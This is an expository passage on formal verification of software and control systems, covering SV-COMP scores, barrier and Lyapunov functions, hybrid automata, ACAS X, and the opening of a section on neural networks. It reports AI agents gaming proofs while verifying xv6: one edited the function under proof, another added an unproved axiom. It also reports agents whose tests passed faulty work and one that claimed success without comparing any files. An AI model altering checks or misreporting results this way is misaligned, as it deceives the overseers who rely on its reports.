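The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) measures how often this happens. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes tests of 61 tools on up to 36,402 tasks involving C programs. For each task, a tool must determine whether a program has a certain property, such as never reaching an error or always terminating. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. Many of the tools use the methods described above, including SAT-style search to a fixed depth and the automatic construction of invariants.

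A correct proof earned 2 points and a correctly identified bug earned 1. A false alarm cost 16 points and a wrong proof 32, so it paid to give no answer when in doubt. For many tasks a tool also had to supply a witness, a certificate that a separate program could confirm. The three tools with the best overall scores did as follows, with the last column worked out by subtraction:

| Tool | Correct | Correct but unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs | Undecided |
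| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 | 19,106 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 | 13,836 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 | 19,892 |

UAutomizer won even though CPAchecker solved more tasks, because the overall score gives small categories as much weight as large ones. About one in 1,700 of UAutomizer's answers was wrong, but it left more than half of the tasks undecided. At least under this scoring system and time limit, the best tools are therefore much more likely to leave a task undecided than to answer it wrongly.

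Results on real software varied widely. In the category tables of SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026), the best score on one large set of Linux device drivers was 3,456 out of 4,440. On code from Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from one another, the best score was 71 out of 1,014, and most tools scored zero or less.

### Proofs of software by AI agents

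These tools work without human help. People have long been able to prove more by supplying the invariants themselves, but the labour involved was the obstacle. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years, according to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025).

AI agents now do much of this work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT. (An operating system's kernel manages memory, files and devices, and is unrelated to a proof checker's kernel.) The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of code and wasn't designed with verification in mind. Agents running Claude Code helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The project took 102 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan and helped design the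 specifications, in prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper.

The proof covers eight processor cores running at once, with interruptions and power failures possible at any moment, so listing the states was infeasible. The proof tracks which part of the system owns each piece of memory, much as the warehouse rules track who owns each cell. It shows, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few specified error messages. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official model of the processor.

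These guarantees cover safety but not liveness, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point to an ordinary test run to show that xv6 does produce output. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program spying on another, and it depends on Rocq and the hardware model being correct.

The agents sometimes cheated. They struggled to prove the correctness of a function that allocates space for a new file. On one attempt, an agent changed the function so that the proof would go through. On another, it added a claim it had not proved as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the code change because the agent had no permission to alter the official code, and the axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom behind the main theorem. The claim turned out to be unprovable because another function had a bug.

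*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes similar problems in a project where agents built verified checkers for other programs' answers. In several cases the agents' own tests passed faulty work, and independent reviews and tests found the faults. One comparison reported success without comparing any files because the file names were wrong.

Other defects remain after a valid proof because the specification was wrong or incomplete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a routine for deriving cryptographic keys passed every check with parts of its calculation swapped.

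A proof about a program also does not cover what the program runs on. In *log who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude test the verified Lean version of zlib with more than 105 million malformed or random inputs. The tests found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and the proof about zlib did not cover it.

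## Checking a continuous system with equations and reachable sets

When a robot's position and speed vary smoothly, a computer can't search its states one by one, so engineers reason about the equations that describe how the robot's state changes.

For a robot driving straight ahead, let x be its position, v its speed, and u the acceleration that its motor or brakes produce. Two differential equations describe the motion:

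x′ = v and v′ = u.

The prime means "rate of change over time". Position changes at a rate equal to the speed, and speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration, u. When the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, u is −2.

A computer can simulate a run by starting from one state and repeatedly working out the state a moment later. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a robot braking from 1 metre per second moves about 1 centimetre in the first step and slows to 0.98 metres per second. Each simulation tests only one starting state. If a pillar stands in the middle of a hall, simulated robots that set off one degree to the left or right pass it safely, but a robot that sets off straight ahead hits it. A Lipschitz bound could cover the gaps between runs, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it did for tests.

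Simulation is still a good way to find faults. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verification program CORA first simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA confirms the violation with a rigorous method, because simulation is only approximate. If none does, CORA still has to attempt a proof that the system meets the specification.

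### Proving that a system settles

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. A system is stable around a target state if runs that start close to the target stay close to it. Engineers usually also want the runs to converge to the target.

Suppose the robot's heading is wrong by an angle e, and its controller turns it back at a rate proportional to the error:

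e′ = −ke, where k is positive.

If k is 2 per second, an error of 10 degrees shrinks at 20 degrees per second at first, and more slowly as it gets smaller. Now let V = e², which is zero when the heading is right and positive otherwise. Its rate of change is

V′ = 2e × e′ = 2e × (−ke) = −2ke².

This is negative whenever there is any error, so V keeps falling. It can't level off above zero, because at any positive value it is still falling at a definite rate. This proves, without calculating any runs, that the error shrinks towards zero from every starting angle.

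V is called a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the whole state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. If V always decreases while the system is away from the target, the system also converges to the target. To prove convergence from every starting state, V must also grow without limit as the distance from the target increases.

The equation for e is easy to solve exactly, but the method also works for equations that are not. If the controller turns the robot according to the sine of the error, then e′ = −k sin e and V′ = −2ke sin e, which is negative for every error between −180 and 180 degrees except zero. At 180 degrees the sine is zero, so a robot facing backwards stays that way. The proof therefore covers a limited set of starting states, called a region of attraction.

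### Proving that a system stays safe

A stable robot can still hit a shelf on its way to the target. To rule that out, engineers use a barrier function, h, which is negative in every unsafe state. They then prove that if h starts at zero or above, the controller can always keep it there.

The robot's braking gives a simple example. Let d be the distance to an obstacle, v the speed towards it, and a the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2a). Define

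h = d − v²/(2a).

This is the distance that would be left if the robot braked fully from now on. While h is at least zero, d can't be negative, so the robot hasn't run into the obstacle.

To see how h changes, note that the distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so d′ = −v. The rate of change of v²/(2a) is v × v′/a. Therefore

h′ = −v − v × v′/a.

Under full braking v′ = −a, which gives h′ = −v + v = 0, so h stops falling. With weaker braking it would keep falling. The robot can drive in any way while h is positive, as long as it brakes fully when h reaches zero. In this idealised model it then stops just as it reaches the obstacle.

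The proof only needs to cover states where h is zero, because a smoothly varying quantity can't become negative without passing through zero. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on individual states.

A barrier function is the continuous counterpart of an inductive invariant. The condition "d is positive" is too weak to support a proof, for the same reason that "no two robots share a cell" was. It allows the robot to be 0.1 metres from a shelf and moving at 2 metres per second, when braking can no longer prevent a collision. Requiring h to be at least zero excludes that state.

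*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses the same formula to keep a car in its lane. Here d is the distance to the edge of a strip that extends 0.9 metres either side of the centre line, v is the car's sideways speed, and a is the largest permitted sideways acceleration, about 2.9 metres per second squared. At that acceleration, a car drifting outwards at 1 metre per second needs 17 centimetres to stop drifting. Steering back that hard keeps h from falling.

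A barrier function has to account for such limits. Suppose the warehouse robot's speed, in metres per second, may never exceed three times its distance from the obstacle in metres. With arbitrarily strong brakes this rule would work, because the robot would slow down smoothly and never reach the obstacle. But at 2 metres per second and 0.67 metres from the obstacle, it would have to brake at 6 metres per second squared. It can brake at only 2, so it needs 1 metre to stop and would hit the obstacle. Wang and colleagues show that a standard way of constructing barrier functions has this fault, because it ignores limits on braking and steering. In their simulation of a car on a race track, the method classed many states as safe even though no permitted control could have kept the car safe from there.

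Engineers can also build a barrier function into a running controller, to override dangerous commands.

### Moving a whole set of states forward

Reachability analysis uses a system's equations to work out all the states it can reach from a set of starting states, without anyone having to invent a function. The exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute, so programs calculate an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe region, no run from those starting states can enter that region.

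Suppose the robot starts somewhere between 0 and 0.1 metres along a corridor and drives at a constant speed between 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second. After one second it must be between 1.0 and 1.2 metres along. If the nearest obstacle is at 1.5 metres, this calculation rules out a collision during that second for infinitely many runs. The program must also enclose the positions between time steps, or it could miss a collision with a thin obstacle. It can handle uncertain quantities in the same way, for example by letting the deceleration be anything from 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second squared.

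Each step can add states that the system can't reach, and the next step carries them forward. Engineers call one common form of this the wrapping effect. For example, if we plot the position of a weight on a frictionless spring against its velocity in suitable units, the motion rotates a square of starting states without changing the square's size. If the program encloses the set in an upright square after every 45-degree turn, each new square has to be about 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the real set is back where it began, but the program's square is 16 times as wide, and after 16 steps it is 256 times as wide. The square soon overlaps an unsafe region, and the analysis then can't prove that the system is safe, even if it is.

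Better shapes reduce this growth. A zonotope is a shape with matching parallel sides that a program can rotate without enlarging it. A Taylor model describes a curved set by a polynomial plus a small allowance for error. Wang and colleagues note that the computation needed for zonotopes grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Nonlinear equations still add error at each step, so the method works best for small starting sets and short periods. Splitting the starting set makes the results more precise but multiplies the computation.

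### Computing the largest safe set

Reachability analysis of this kind checks a particular controller, while Hamilton-Jacobi analysis determines whether any controller could keep the system safe starting from a given state.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a value, which is the smallest distance the system would ever have from the unsafe region if it acted as well as possible from then on. If the value is negative, nothing can prevent a failure. For the braking robot, the value is d − v²/(2a), which is the barrier function derived above.

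For most systems nobody can find such a formula, so a computer calculates the values on a grid of states. It first sets each grid point's value to its distance from the unsafe region. It then replaces each value with the smaller of that distance and the best value the system could reach in one time step, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The states with values of zero or more approximate the largest possible safe set. The calculation can also include disturbances, such as gusts of wind, by assuming the worst possible disturbance at every step.

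The main limitation is the size of the grid. Wang and colleagues' race-track car has five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), and their grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 has about 159 million points. A grid for six variables with 101 values each has more than 10^12 points and would take several terabytes to store, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables.

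Using a coarser grid can undermine the guarantee. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that a calculation for a vehicle with six variables took more than 115 hours, even on a reduced grid. The resulting controller still crashed in simulation before completing three laps, because the values it estimated between grid points were too inaccurate. Neural networks can approximate the values without a grid and so handle more variables, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes, but someone then has to verify the approximation.

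### Why the right function can be hard to find

Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid the grid, but there is no general method for finding either. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of stable systems have Lyapunov functions. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) point out in *Global Lyapunov functions* that those proofs don't show how to find one.

The usual approach is to choose a form for V, such as a polynomial of degree four, and have a computer search for suitable coefficients. In one technique, the computer looks for coefficients that make V and −V′ sums of squares, which can't be negative. According to Alfarano and colleagues, programs that do this need a lot of computing power and fail once a system has more than a few variables.

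A stable system may also have no Lyapunov function of the chosen form. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) discusses a small example:

x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y.

The function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves that every run converges to zero, but no polynomial can serve as a Lyapunov function because x can grow so much before it shrinks. If y starts at 10, x first grows to about 800 times its starting value.

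In July 2026, Liu and Fitzsimmons showed in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* that a stable homogeneous system, in which every term has the same degree, can lack a polynomial Lyapunov function. Some researchers had hoped that one always existed. The paper's example has two cubic equations with whole-number coefficients. Liu and Fitzsimmons wrote down a non-polynomial Lyapunov function for it, and they checked the main result in Lean. They also noted that nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide stability for all systems of polynomial equations, a question the mathematician Vladimir Arnold had raised in the 1970s.

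### Exact questions and tolerances

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, a programme director at the UK research agency ARIA, describes Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate. But checking a certificate can take a lot of computation, and is sometimes impossible. To check a barrier function h for a given controller, a computer has to determine whether h is falling in any state where it equals zero, and there are usually infinitely many such states.

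If the formulas contain only polynomials, an algorithm by the logician Alfred Tarski can always answer the question, though it may take far too long. But a robot that turns has sines and cosines in its equations, such as x′ = v cos θ at speed v and heading θ. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, explain that once formulas can contain the sine function, no algorithm can answer every such question exactly.

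Smooth functions can express problems about whole numbers. The sine of πn is zero exactly when n is a whole number, so a formula containing sines can state that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has such a solution.

Restricting the variables to a bounded range doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a computer calculates the gap between a robot and a shelf as 0.000 metres. It can calculate more digits, but if they are all zeros, it still can't determine whether the gap is exactly zero or just too small to show up in the digits calculated so far.

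Gao and colleagues showed that allowing a small tolerance, written δ (delta), solves this problem when all the variables have bounded ranges. Suppose the engineers choose a tolerance of 1 millimetre and ask whether the gap is always greater than zero. The algorithm is certain to finish with one of two answers:

- The gap is greater than zero in every state.
- The gap is 1 millimetre or less in at least one state.

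An answer that the gap is always positive proves that the system is safe. The other answer could mean a collision or only a near miss. If the smallest gap is half a millimetre, both answers are true and the algorithm may give either. Engineers can then choose a smaller tolerance or redesign the system to leave a wider gap, which is probably sensible anyway.

The problem can still be very hard. Gao and colleagues proved that the general problem with a tolerance is PSPACE-complete when the formulas involve solutions of differential equations with a Lipschitz bound. Deciding whether a plan exists in standard propositional planning is also PSPACE-complete. By this measure, allowing a tolerance makes an unsolvable continuous problem about as hard as this discrete one.

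### Certificates found by AI

Because people struggle to find these functions, researchers increasingly train neural networks to represent them. A typical program adjusts the network until it satisfies the Lyapunov conditions at many sample states. A verifier then looks for states where the conditions fail, and the program adds any such states to the training data.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for an inverted pendulum with two state variables and for a path-following system. To cover the states between the training samples, they divided the region into cells and calculated an upper limit on how much the Lyapunov function V can change in one time step from any state in each cell. If every limit is negative, V falls at every step from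 any state in those cells. They left out a small area around the target, where the decrease is too slight to verify numerically, so the proof can show that the system gets close to the target but not that it converges to it exactly.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) deals with that gap by analysing the area near the target separately. Its neural controller holds an iron ball at a set height in a system with three state variables. The dReal solver, which uses δ-decisions, verified the Lyapunov conditions in the rest of the region.

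Language models can instead propose explicit formulas for Lyapunov functions. To create training examples without having to find a Lyapunov function for a given system, Alfarano and colleagues chose a function at random and then constructed a system for which it was a Lyapunov function. The trained model found Lyapunov functions for 10.1 per cent of a set of random polynomial systems, compared with 2.1 per cent for the best existing tools.

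General-purpose language models have since gone further with the help of proof checkers. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model propose Lyapunov and barrier functions for 105 systems, 25 of which had at least five variables. Automatic solvers or Lean then had to prove every condition exactly, and failed attempts went back to the model. This produced verified certificates for 81 of the systems, but for only eight of 14 new high-dimensional ones.

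One of the systems had two variables, x and y, and a cosine in its equations. The model proposed a controller and the barrier function 1 − x² − y². Solvers proved three of the four conditions but ran out of time on the one containing the cosine. A Lean proof of that condition succeeded on the third attempt.

Requiring exact conditions reduces how many systems count as verified. By their own standards, five older tools verified 19 of the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. Only 11 of those 19 certificates held up when Cao and colleagues removed shortcuts such as tolerances and excluded areas around the target. Cao and colleagues' own method verified 40 of the 51. AI has therefore made certificates much easier to find, but many of the verified systems are still much smaller than a robot arm with 12 state variables.

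### What the proof assumes about the machine

All these proofs depend on the numbers in the equations. The warehouse robot's barrier function uses a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Suppose dust on the floor reduces this to 1.5. At 2 metres per second, the robot still begins braking 1 metre from a shelf, but it now needs 1.33 metres to stop. It hits the shelf at 1 metre per second, although the derivation contains no mistake.

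Mass can have a similar effect, but the engineers need to know whether the brakes or the tyres limit the deceleration. If the brakes can produce only a fixed force, a load that doubles the robot's total mass halves its deceleration and increases the braking distance from 1 metre to 2. If the grip of the tyres is the limit, the load makes much less difference, because grip increases with weight.

The formula also assumes that the brakes act immediately. If the robot travels at constant speed during its 0.1-second delay, the corrected function is h = d − 0.1v − v²/(2a). Ames and colleagues likewise assume no reaction delay when they derive barrier functions for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They also leave out air resistance, but that omission is safe because air resistance helps the car slow down.

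Engineers can allow for disturbances by assuming a limit on their size. If a slope or a push can reduce the robot's deceleration by at most 0.5 metres per second squared, replacing a with a − 0.5 in the original formula gives a barrier function that works for every disturbance up to that limit. The robot has to start braking 1.33 metres from an obstacle instead of 1 metre. A larger allowance would cover stronger pushes, but the robot would have to keep further from obstacles or drive more slowly.

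The equation d′ = −v also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover a metre during the second that the robot takes to stop from full speed. The robot would have to start braking 2 metres away, and they would still collide unless the person stopped when the robot did. In their cruise-control proof, Ames and colleagues allow the car in front to brake, but only up to a fixed maximum deceleration. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the proof no longer applies.

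## Systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion

The warehouse robot's planner chooses between grid cells, while differential equations describe the motion of its wheels and brakes. A proof about one leaves out the other, so engineers need a model that contains both jumps and smooth change to cover the two together.

### Hybrid automata

The usual model of such a system is a hybrid automaton. It has a finite number of modes, and in each mode differential equations describe how the continuous variables change. Each mode has a condition that must stay true while the system is in it. A switch between modes can happen only when its own condition is true, and it can reset variables to new values. The system's state is its current mode and the values of all its variables.

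Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* describes a thermostat with two modes, on and off. When the heater is off, the temperature x falls according to x′ = −0.1x. The heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees, and it must come on by 18. The automaton doesn't fix the exact switching temperature, so it covers every thermostat that switches on somewhere in that range.

The automaton below describes the warehouse robot driving in a straight line. Its variables are the position x, the speed v and a clock c. A separate mode, "react", represents the 0.1-second delay before the brakes act.

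| Mode | Motion | Stays while | Next mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive | x′ = v, v′ between 0 and 1 | v ≤ 2 | React, when the sensors detect an obstacle; reset c to 0 |
| React | x′ = v, v′ = 0, c′ = 1 | c ≤ 0.1 | Brake, when c = 0.1 |
| Brake | x′ = v, v′ = −2 | v ≥ 0 | Wait, when v = 0 |
| Wait | x′ = 0, v′ = 0 | No limit | Drive, when the way is clear |

Henzinger also describes a railway gate whose safety depends on a controller's reaction time. A train signals its approach 1,000 metres away and then travels at up to 50 metres per second. The gate takes 10 seconds to close, and it must be closed whenever the train is within 10 metres. The fastest train covers the first 990 metres in 19.8 seconds, so the controller has at most 9.8 seconds to react.

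### A valid grid proof and a collision

Suppose the robot is in cell 3 of a corridor, cell 4 is free and a box stands at the near edge of cell 5. The plan is to move into cell 4 and wait there. It is easy to prove on the grid that this plan never takes the robot into an occupied cell.

On the warehouse floor, the front of the robot crosses into cell 4 at 2 metres per second, just as its sensors detect the box 1 metre ahead. The robot covers 0.2 metres in react mode, which leaves 0.8 metres for braking. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it hits the box at √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.8), or about 0.9 metres per second.

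The grid proof is valid, but only for a robot that can stop within the cell it has entered.

Before trusting a robot's grid plan, engineers have to prove that the robot can carry out every step the grid allows, from every position and speed it might have when the step begins. In each case, its motion must stay inside the cells the planner has set aside for it and end in a state from which it can carry out the next step.

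In this example, the stopping distance of 0.1v + v²/4 metres is no more than 1 metre if the speed v is at most about 1.81 metres per second. If the engineers limit the speed to 1.8 metres per second, the robot stops in 0.99 metres and the original plan works. They could instead make the cells larger. Either way, they have to assume that nothing falls into a cell while the robot is crossing it.

### Building a grid that engineers can trust

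Engineers call the replacement of a detailed model by a simpler one abstraction. A general way to build a discrete abstraction of a continuous system comes from Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*. It relies on a relation called an ε-approximate bisimulation, where ε (epsilon) is the largest error that the engineers will accept. The relation pairs states of the continuous system with states of the grid so that:

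- The two states in a pair are at most ε apart.
- For every move the continuous system can make, the grid has a move that leads to another pair.
- For every move on the grid, the continuous system has a move that leads to another pair.

If a grid plan stays more than ε away from every obstacle, the real robot can follow it and be clear of the obstacles at the end of each time step. The engineers have to allow separately for its motion between steps. The third condition is enough to make a successful grid plan usable. But without the second condition, engineers who found no plan on the grid would learn nothing about whether the real robot could do the task.

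Pola and colleagues proved that such a model exists for every ε above zero if any two runs of the system with the same inputs converge in a precise sense. If the system's states lie in a bounded region, the grid is finite.

Convergence keeps rounding errors from building up because it shrinks the old ones. Suppose the distance between any two runs halves every second, the model advances in one-second steps, and the grid points are 10 centimetres apart. Rounding to the nearest point adds an error of at most 5 centimetres along each axis. If the real and modelled positions differ by 10 centimetres, convergence cuts the difference to 5 over the next second, and the new rounding adds at most 5. An error that starts at 10 centimetres or less therefore never exceeds 10 centimetres, however long the run.

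The warehouse robot's position errors don't shrink by themselves. Two robots that start 10 centimetres apart and get the same motor commands stay 10 centimetres apart, so rounding errors of 5 centimetres per step could add up to a metre after 20 steps. The robot needs a feedback controller that keeps steering it back towards its planned position. Engineers can use a Lyapunov function for the gap between two runs to prove that the controller works.

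Disturbances, such as a push, add a further difficulty because the controller can't determine them. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) points out that a control strategy designed on the earlier kind of grid model can't be transferred to a system with disturbances. The paper proves that suitable models exist under a stronger relation, but leaves how to construct them for nonlinear systems to future work.

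### Which hybrid systems an algorithm can check

In some hybrid systems, the continuous states already fall into finitely many groups, so an exact grid isn't needed. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, studied automata whose only continuous variables are clocks. All the clocks run at the same rate, and a switch can reset a clock to zero or depend on how a clock's reading compares with a fixed number.

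Such an automaton has infinitely many states, because a clock can show any real number. But suppose it has two clocks, x and y. If x shows 0.3 and y shows 0.7, y will reach 1 first. The same is true if they show 0.2 and 0.9, so the automaton can make the same switches in the same order from either state. The possible switches depend only on the whole-number part of each reading and on which clock has the larger fraction. Once a clock has passed the largest number that the automaton compares it with, its exact reading no longer matters.

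If a timed automaton compares clock x with numbers up to 2 and clock y with numbers up to 1, all possible clock readings fall into 28 regions. Because the number of regions is finite, a computer can search them in the same way as the states of a discrete system, and the search always finishes. State explosion is still a problem, though. For ten clocks that the automaton compares with numbers up to 10, Alur and Dill's upper limit on the number of regions is about 10^23.

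In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) studied when such algorithms become impossible. They allowed variables to change at any rate within a range, like the water level in a tank that falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. An algorithm can still determine which states are reachable if the automaton resets a variable whenever its range of rates changes and never compares two such variables. Real quantities rarely meet the reset condition. The water level doesn't jump to a new value when the valve opens, nor does the robot's position when it starts to brake.

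Without that condition, even one stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause, is enough to rule out a general algorithm. The proof uses machines that have two counters and can add one to a counter, subtract one from it or test whether it is zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so the halting problem is undecidable for them.

A timed automaton with a stopwatch can store a counter's value n as a clock reading of 2^(1−n), so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. To lower the counter by one, it doubles the reading by running the stopwatch for the length of the reading, pausing it, and later running it for the same length again. To raise the counter by one, it guesses half the reading, doubles the guess and checks that the result matches the original reading. An algorithm that could always determine which states such an automaton can reach would therefore solve the halting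 problem.

Henzinger reports that the results are not significantly different in a version where only bundles of almost identical runs count. This version addresses the objection that no real stopwatch can measure 2^−100 seconds.

A program can compute the states reachable after one switch, then two, and so on. If an unsafe state is reachable, the program will eventually find it, at least for the automata that Henzinger and colleagues studied. If the system is safe, the search may finish or run forever.

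### Infinitely many switches in a finite time

A hybrid model can also break down when it switches faster and faster. In *Hybrid Control Systems*, Johansson defines a Zeno execution as one with infinitely many discrete transitions in a finite time. The name comes from the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many parts.

The simplest example is a bouncing ball that loses a fixed fraction of its speed at every impact. If it keeps half its speed and the first bounce lasts 1 second, the next ones last ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a second. The model fits infinitely many bounces into 2 seconds and doesn't describe what happens afterwards. According to *Enclosing the Behavior of a Hybrid System* (2013), simulators had been forced either to ignore some events in such cases or to risk looping for ever.

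*Analysis of Zeno behaviors in a class of hybrid systems* (Heymann, Lin and colleagues, 2005) describes a more serious case, in which a controller switches faster and faster but still fails to keep some condition true. Suppose two tanks each leak 2 litres a second and share one hose that delivers 3 litres a second. The controller moves the hose to a tank whenever that tank falls to its minimum level. At the start, the hose has just moved to tank A, which is at its minimum, and tank B is 2 litres above its own. After 1 second, B reaches its minimum and the hose moves there. The next move comes ½ second later, then ¼, and so on.

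Together the tanks lose 1 litre a second, so after 2 seconds no spare water is left. In the model, however, the hose switches between the tanks infinitely many times before then. Someone could therefore prove that neither tank ever falls below its minimum, because no finite sequence of steps reaches 2 seconds. A real hose takes time to move, and at least one tank would fall below its minimum.

Henzinger notes that engineers can build a design only if it lets time go on without limit, and that combining two such designs may produce one that doesn't. Requiring a minimum time between switches restores this property. The robot automaton above has it because it must spend 0.1 seconds in react mode during each cycle through its modes.

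### A proof about aircraft collision avoidance

People can still prove that a particular hybrid system is safe without a general algorithm. One of the most detailed examples concerns ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to warn pilots about other aircraft. It gives only vertical instructions, called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

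ACAS X chooses advisories from a huge table of scores (researchers have since trained neural networks to replace tables of this kind). An optimisation program computed the scores to make near collisions unlikely without alerting pilots too often. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers to determine when its advisories were safe. They made these assumptions:

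- The system knows the position and velocity of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision-avoidance system of its own.
- The pilot's aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a set delay, at most 5 seconds for most advisories, and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.

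For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of intruder positions from which no near collision can happen if the pilot complies. Suppose the two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and the pilot responds at once to "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". After about 3.1 seconds the aircraft is climbing at that rate and has gained 39 feet. After about 5.6 seconds it is 100 feet above the intruder, or more if the pilot climbs harder. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder needs longer than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally.

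The hybrid model repeats three steps any number of times. First, ACAS X keeps its present advisory or chooses a new one whose safe region contains the intruder. Then the pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies. Finally, both aircraft move according to

r′ = −s, h′ = −v and v′ = a,

where r is the horizontal distance, s the closing speed, h the intruder's height relative to the pilot's aircraft, v that aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and a its acceleration.

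The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that no near collision occurs in this model if the intruder starts in the safe region for the first advisory. The safe region works like an inductive invariant because the intruder remains in it after any permitted new advisory and during the motion that follows. The proof covers infinitely many flight paths and any number of advisories. Further proofs cover the pilot's delay and cases where ACAS X gives no instruction.

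These theorems describe advisories that stay within the safe regions, and the real table might contain some that don't. Jeannin and colleagues therefore checked the table's advisory at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a 3-second pilot delay, 97.7 per cent of the points either had a provably safe advisory or had no provably safe alternative. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the table gave an advisory that they couldn't prove safe, even though a provably safe one was available.

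Some of these advisories would create a danger. In one case, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot climbs at the same rate. If nobody intervened, the aircraft would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb, so the pilot levels off and the aircraft pass only 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began improving. Simulation tests had independently revealed a similar fault.

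Many of the 15 billion cases are less alarming, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows an advisory for ever, while ACAS X can correct it a second later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore counted only cases in which a different first advisory would have been provably safe and they couldn't prove that a later advisory would prevent a near collision. That left between 32 million and 899 million cases, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

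The assumptions about the intruder are probably the biggest weakness of the proof. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later argued in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that such severe restrictions on the intruder's manoeuvres make the guarantees less useful in real encounters. But the safe regions don't depend on any one version of the table, so researchers can reuse them, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) did to study how to carry proofs over to altered models.

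The check of the table also covered only its grid points. Between them, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points, so an advisory can score best inside a grid cell without being the best at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

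## Verifying neural networks alone and in a control loop

The ACAS X table has separate entries, so researchers could at least check its advice at every grid point. A neural network that replaces the table accepts any combination of input values, so a proof has to cover every input in a region, such as every position of the other aircraft within a certain range.

### Flat pieces and a search

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and applies a fixed function to z. Verification researchers most often study the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise.

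Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

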